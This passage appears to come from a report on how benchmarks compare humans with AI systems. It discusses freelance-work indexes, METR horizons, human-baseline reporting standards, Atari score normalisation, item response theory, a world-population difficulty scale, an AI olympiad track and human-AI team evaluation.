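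The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval consists largely of office documents, while many of the freelance projects require animation, 3D models, audio or video. The grading also differs, because a GDPval grader who dislikes both results still has to choose one or call a tie, whereas an evaluator for the index can reject a result that no client would accept.

METR's curve also overestimates success on freelance projects. For an 11.5-hour task, it predicts a success rate of about 20% for a model at GPT-5's level and about 68% for a model with a 27-hour horizon. The best scores on the index were 2.5% in 2025 and 41.3% in 2026. The comparisons are rough because the tests used different models and counted human hours differently, but they suggest that models have been catching up on freelance work and that it remains harder for them than checkable software tasks of the same length.

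Some of that difference comes from training. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a computer could score all of METR's original tasks, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns for the same reason that the recent speed-up in AI progress may not extend to work that is harder to verify. A test made only of checkable tasks therefore measures models on the kind of work where developers can most easily improve them.

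The best evidence for this effect comes from changing only the scoring. METR did this in follow-up work and found that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. GDPval similarly tested whether self-contained tasks are easier by shortening its requests, and GPT-5's score fell. Selecting tasks that are self-contained or can be scored automatically therefore raises AI scores.

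Neither kind of selection can explain everything. The Remote Labor Index has no automatic checks, but its projects are self-contained because the freelancers supplied everything needed to complete them. Leading agents still failed almost all of them in 2025. Selecting for self-contained tasks may explain more of the gap between the index and Epoch AI's test, where models have to gather context, but the two also differ in subject and in how strict the graders are.

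Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80% reliability, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores, so the ratios are less certain than they look, but estimation error alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

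Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks staff give to AI may be impossible. A person would fail at those too, and counting them makes the model's horizon look shorter. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't have this problem, because they include only tasks that somebody had already finished.

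## Methods for putting people and AI on one scale

Nobody can easily convert a bar exam percentile into a programming rating, or a medal into working hours. Researchers and contest organisers have proposed several ways to compare people and AI more consistently. Some only require better reporting, while others try to measure every test-taker, human or AI, on a single scale.

### Reporting the human side of the test

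In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues used a checklist to review 115 human baselines. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure reliably how far AI is ahead of or behind people. Romero and colleagues list the main faults such reviews have found: small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no margins of error.

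*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 49 include a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit for the human participants. The others may have set no limit, but readers can't tell whether people spent seconds or minutes on each image.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, shows what a checklist can require. Developers should state:

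- how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them
- what the people scored, with a reason if the human figure is a different statistic from the model's, such as a best score next to an average
- what resources the people could use, and how their test differed from the model's
- if there is no human baseline, why one would be unsuitable or impractical

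The third item would catch the mismatched GPQA scores on Artificial Analysis's page.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found noticeable differences. STREAM came out that August, after the reports, so the comparison shows how far normal practice was from the standard. It doesn't show that the developers ignored STREAM or whether companies will follow it.

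### What a checklist would miss

A comparison between people and AI can be unfair even when it is fully disclosed. When Declerck and colleagues examined claims of "superhuman" language understanding in 2023, the human baseline ranked 8th on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 30th on SQuAD2.0, a test of reading comprehension, partly for reasons that had little to do with understanding.

In SQuAD's first version, workers marked the shortest phrase in a passage that answered a question. The researchers took one worker's phrase as the human answer and compared it with the phrases other workers had chosen. Someone who understood the passage but included an extra word could lose credit for an exact match. The best system led people by 8.3 points on exact match. The instructions also suggested that workers spend two minutes on every five questions.

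Declerck and colleagues also found mistakes in the official answers. One question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage calls shower gel a "perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the official answer is yes. A careful reader who answers no loses the mark, while a system trained on similar questions may have learned patterns that lead it to the official answer. Finding this problem requires checking the questions, because reporting how many people took the test would not reveal it.

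Official guidance on human comparisons is still limited. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The guide recommends human baselines where evaluators want to compare AI with other ways of doing a task, and adds that the baselines "should themselves be statistically robust". A baseline can show, for example, whether 10% is a good score on a very hard test. But the guide doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to assess whether AI can do specialised tasks at a professional level, the two topics that matter most for claims about experts.

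The guide also says that evaluators should always score answers the same way but may tailor prompts to each model when they want to find out the most it can do. That is sensible for comparing models, but in a comparison with people, the model may get the best of many prompts while the people get one set of instructions. On the bar exam, the choice of prompt alone changed GPT-4's percentile considerably.

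### The Atari player at 100%

Evaluators also have to decide which human performance to use as the yardstick. Researchers who train programs to play old Atari video games usually report scores on this scale:

normalised score = 100% × (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0% and the human tester scores 100%. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call this human baseline a "beginner" one. They put the world records for 58 games on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%.

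Suppose random play earns 100 points in a game, the beginner 600, a program 1,100 and the record holder 22,100. The program scores 200% on the usual scale, where the beginner's score counts as 100%. If the record counts as 100% instead, the program scores 1,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 4.5%. Rainbow, then a leading program, had similar results. Its median score was about 200% measured against the beginner and 4.2% against the world records, and it beat the record in only two games.

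None of these figures shows what percentage of people would beat the program. In some easy games, a program that never loses a life earns points roughly in proportion to playing time, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. A score of 200% in such a game doesn't mean the program is twice as good as the tester.

World records are also a flawed baseline. Each is the best result among everyone who submitted a score, so a full set of records combines the results of different specialists, like the panels that solved every ARC-AGI puzzle. Record holders played for several hours, whereas researchers usually stopped programs after 30 minutes. But when Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit in their own runs, Rainbow's median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%, so playing time explains little of the gap.

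The records are the right comparison for a claim that an AI beats the best human players. Researchers would need scores from a sample of ordinary players to support a claim about them, and neither yardstick provides those.

### Linking tests with item response theory

Item response theory makes it possible to compare test-takers who answered different questions. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each test-taker together. PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' school skills, uses it. The simplest version has the same curve as Codeforces problem ratings:

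chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the test-taker's skill and b is the question's difficulty. The unit is called a logit and equals about 174 Codeforces rating points. A test-taker whose skill is one logit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly.

Suppose Ana answers questions 1 to 10, Ben answers questions 11 to 20, and each gets seven right. Their scores alone can't show who is better, because one set may be harder. But if other people answer all 20 questions and do worse on the last ten, those ten must be harder, so Ben gets the higher estimate of skill. In the same way, an AI system that attempted only some of a contest's problems could get a skill estimate on the contestants' scale.

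A shared scale works only if problems that are harder for people are also harder for the system. The simple version of the method also requires the gaps in difficulty between problems to match.

In an invented example, people's skill follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of a test's questions are easy, with a difficulty of −1 for people, and half are hard, with a difficulty of +1. A person of average skill gets 73% of the easy questions right and 27% of the hard ones.

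| | Easy questions correct | Hard questions correct | Percentile from easy questions | Percentile from hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 73% | 27% | 50 | 50 |
| System B | 50% | 50% | 16 | 84 |

Suppose two AI systems take a test made up of one set of questions that people find easy and one set that people find hard. System A does worse on the hard set, as people do, and gets the same percentile on either set. System B scores equally well on both sets. Its developer could test it on only the hard questions and report that it beats 84% of people, while a critic could use only the easy ones and report 16%. Using all the questions puts both systems at the 50th percentile, which hides this difference.

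The ten-problem contest is a more extreme case. A system that solves three of the four problems it can read would get a high skill estimate, and the formula would predict some success on the six problems with diagrams, though the system would solve none of them.

### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gives an example from the International Olympiad in Informatics. On three tasks from different years, the average contestant scored between 36.8 and 38.5 points out of 100. An AI system averaged 67.0 on one of the tasks and 24.9 on another. The different conditions for contestants and AI don't easily explain such a large difference between tasks. The AI did best on the oldest task and worst on the newest, so it may have seen solutions to the older ones in training.

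Evidence from larger sets of questions is mixed. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics questions from 35 models' answers and found a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings of difficulty. Ratings can differ from how people perform, so this may understate the agreement between difficulty for models and for people, but García-Hidalgo's comparison of results on Spanish health exams found a similarly weak correlation. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites studies in which language models preserved much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varied widely between subjects and tests.

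Specialists in educational testing have a standard way to check the assumption question by question. They look for differential item functioning, which means that two groups with the same overall skill have different chances of answering a particular question correctly. To compare people with models, a researcher would:

1. estimate every question's difficulty separately from the people's answers and from the models' answers
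2. line up the two scales using anchor questions, which are assumed to be equally hard for both groups
3. flag the questions whose difficulty still differs by more than chance would explain

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) ran this kind of check on language models, comparing their answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. An average of 48% of the questions tested from MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, had a significantly different difficulty in the other language, as did 32% from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Across both tests, the average shift was enough to change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. If translation can change a question's difficulty this much for models, some questions probably also differ in difficulty between people and models.

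*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) comes closer to comparing people with a model. The researchers estimated the difficulty of 14 questionnaire items from people's answers, then had a language model answer as a range of invented people. Relative to the other items, two about malware were 1.8 logits harder for the model than for people. On a right-or-wrong question, a shift of that size would cut a 50% chance of success to 14%. However, the questionnaire recorded what people said they could do, not how well they did it.

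If every question is easier for a model by the same amount, the check can't detect it, because no question stands out and the model simply looks more skilled. The result also depends on the choice of anchor questions, and nobody can be sure in advance which questions are equally hard for people and machines. Researchers also need answers from many models, and models that share training data don't provide much independent evidence.

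Researchers could drop the flagged questions, but selecting questions by how people and models answered them would exaggerate how well the two agree. Where the disagreement follows a pattern, separate ratings for, say, text problems and problems with diagrams would be more informative.

### One person in a hundred

Romero and colleagues propose a scale that doesn't depend on who happened to take a test. They define a question's difficulty by the share of the world's population, p, that would answer it correctly:

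L = −log_B(p)

If the scale's base B is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. Percentiles bunch together near 100, but this scale keeps rising as questions get harder.

Nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues start with results from tests including PISA and an intelligence test taken by British adults aged 40 to 69. They give a language model a test question, a description of the test-takers and the share who answered correctly. The model then estimates how many people worldwide would answer correctly, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language, and for how much people forget after leaving school.

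For example, in one PISA question, students calculate a man's walking speed from a formula and the length of his steps. The prompt includes the fact that 19% of the 15-year-olds in the PISA sample answered it correctly. If the language model estimates that 10% of all people would answer it correctly, the question is at level 1.0. If it estimates 5%, the level is 1.3.

### How well the estimates work

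Romero and colleagues checked the method by having language models predict the results of a full group of test-takers from those of a subgroup, such as the younger people. The two checks had very different results:

| Test | Average error of language models | Correlation of their estimates with true results | Correlation of unadjusted subgroup results with true results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | 3 to 4 percentage points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
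| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 12 to 16 percentage points | about 0.5 to 0.7 | about 0.83 |

Adjusting the figures cut the average error on ICAR from 6.8 points to between 3.0 and 4.3. On TIMSS, the adjusted figures tracked the true results less closely than the unadjusted ones did. Romero and colleagues expect better models and training data to close this gap, but for now the method seems unreliable for school subjects taught differently around the world.

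Even the good result on ICAR doesn't show that the method works for the whole world. The subgroup was part of the group whose results the language model had to predict, which makes the task easier. About three quarters of the people in ICAR's original sample lived in the United States, and their average age was 26. Predicting results for everyone alive from theirs is a much larger extrapolation, and there are no actual worldwide results to check it against.

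An average error in percentage points can also hide large errors in level. Estimating 47% when the true share is 50% changes the level by only 0.03, but estimating 1% when the true share is 4%, also a 3-point error, raises the level from 1.4 to 2.0. Small errors in the share therefore have the largest effect on hard questions, which matter most for measuring strong AI systems.

The language models that estimate difficulty may be biased. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested how well language models judge the difficulty of reading and writing questions for people. All of them struggled to recognise the hard questions, and GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. This kind of bias would place questions too low on the world scale and make AI systems that solve them look less capable. Romero and colleagues give the language model a real success rate as a starting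 point, which should limit the problem.

They also had a language model rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, usually from 0 to 5, and compared these ratings with the estimated difficulty for people. If the ratings followed the formula with a base of 10, each step up would divide the share of people who succeed by 10. The base was about 32 for the amount of work a question involves, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. A base of 1 means that questions rated higher for comprehension were no harder for people. Until researchers fix those ratings, a high level in comprehension is of little use for comparing an AI system with people.

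A scale based on everyone alive includes young children and people with dementia, which Romero and colleagues acknowledge may make "human level" easier for AI to reach. They want to use the world population as a unit of measurement, like the metre, and place narrower groups such as students or doctors on the same scale. Supporting a claim about experts would still require results from experts.

### An olympiad with a track for AI

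Another approach is to give people and AI systems the same new problems at the same time. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for secondary-school students, tried this in Astana in August 2026. The human contest had 473 students from 108 countries, according to TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

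Under IOAI's rules, AI entrants received three problems at the start of each of the two human rounds. They had six hours per round and could make up to 50 submissions per problem. The problems involve writing code that trains machine-learning models. People could start the AI system and restart it after a technical failure, but they couldn't correct its work.

Companies ran their systems on their own hardware, with no limit on computing power. The code that a system submitted ran on a standard machine with one graphics processor, so extra computing power could help a system find a solution but not run it. Entrants also had to declare their tools and were expected to publish the cost in dollars, the time taken and the number of tokens. This disclosure doesn't equalise resources, but it lets readers see what was used to produce a result. The programming olympiad's draft rules did not require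 it.

Under the rules on IOAI's *AI Model Track* page, an entrant can't withdraw after taking part, but it has 48 hours after seeing its results to choose between its own name and a pseudonym. The leaderboard therefore includes every system, which is a clear improvement on the legal studies in which vendors could remove their products. Some selective publicity is still possible. An organisation could enter up to three systems and, if it may choose separately for each, put its name only to the best.

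The track also awards medals, but IOAI bases them on each AI system's percentile among the AI entries alone, so a system could win gold even if every entry did worse than the typical student. IOAI planned to publish only the systems' percentiles, not their scores, and to make any comparison with people itself. By contrast, readers of *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* can compare its AI system's score with the best student's because both are in the same points.

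IOAI allowed about six weeks after the contest for checking and approval, so results were due in September 2026. No rankings appear to be public as of early December. IOAI also promised to release the tasks and data within six weeks so that outsiders could test other systems. Those later tests would lack the main advantage of a joint contest, which is that nobody has seen the problems before.

### Is ranking the right question?

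Even a perfectly fair ranking may not be what a user needs. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers pay too much attention to whether a system can beat a person working alone. They would rather ask how much better a person can do with the system's help.

Part of the argument for testing people and AI as teams is that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so tests that pit AI against people encourage them to build systems that replace workers. Team tests would reward other abilities, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty. This is a reason to change what researchers measure, but it doesn't make existing rankings wrong.

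Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the most accurate system may not make the best partner. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that making a model more accurate on its own can make the human-AI team less effective, because people struggle to predict how a complex model will behave. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are easy to spot, so a person corrects 80% of them and the team is right 98% of the time. Another system is right 93% of the time, but its mistakes look convincing, so the person corrects only 20% of them and the team is right 94.4% of the time. Most users would be better off with the first system, even though the second ranks higher on its own.

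Working with an AI system doesn't always improve people's work. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Chan in which feedback from a language model helped non-experts produce creative work closer to expert quality, but having the model write the main content made experts' work worse. Because the benefit depends on who uses the system and how, a test of people working with AI needs a well-chosen group of participants as much as a ranking does. The Swedish breast-screening trial is a good model because it tested radiologists in their normal work.

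Team tests are also slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues propose keeping cheap tests of AI alone as a first stage, then using simulated users, and saving tests with real people mainly for systems close to release. They warn that simulated users probably show too little of the bias, tiredness and variety of real ones. The questionnaire study with the malware items supports that concern. When its language model answered repeatedly as the same invented person, the answers varied only about a third as much as a statistical model based on real people's answers would predict.

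Kulveit and colleagues want to keep standalone tests, and they give self-driving cars as a case that clearly needs them. A sleeping passenger can't correct the car's mistakes, so it matters how well the car drives without help. The same is true of any AI system whose work nobody will check.
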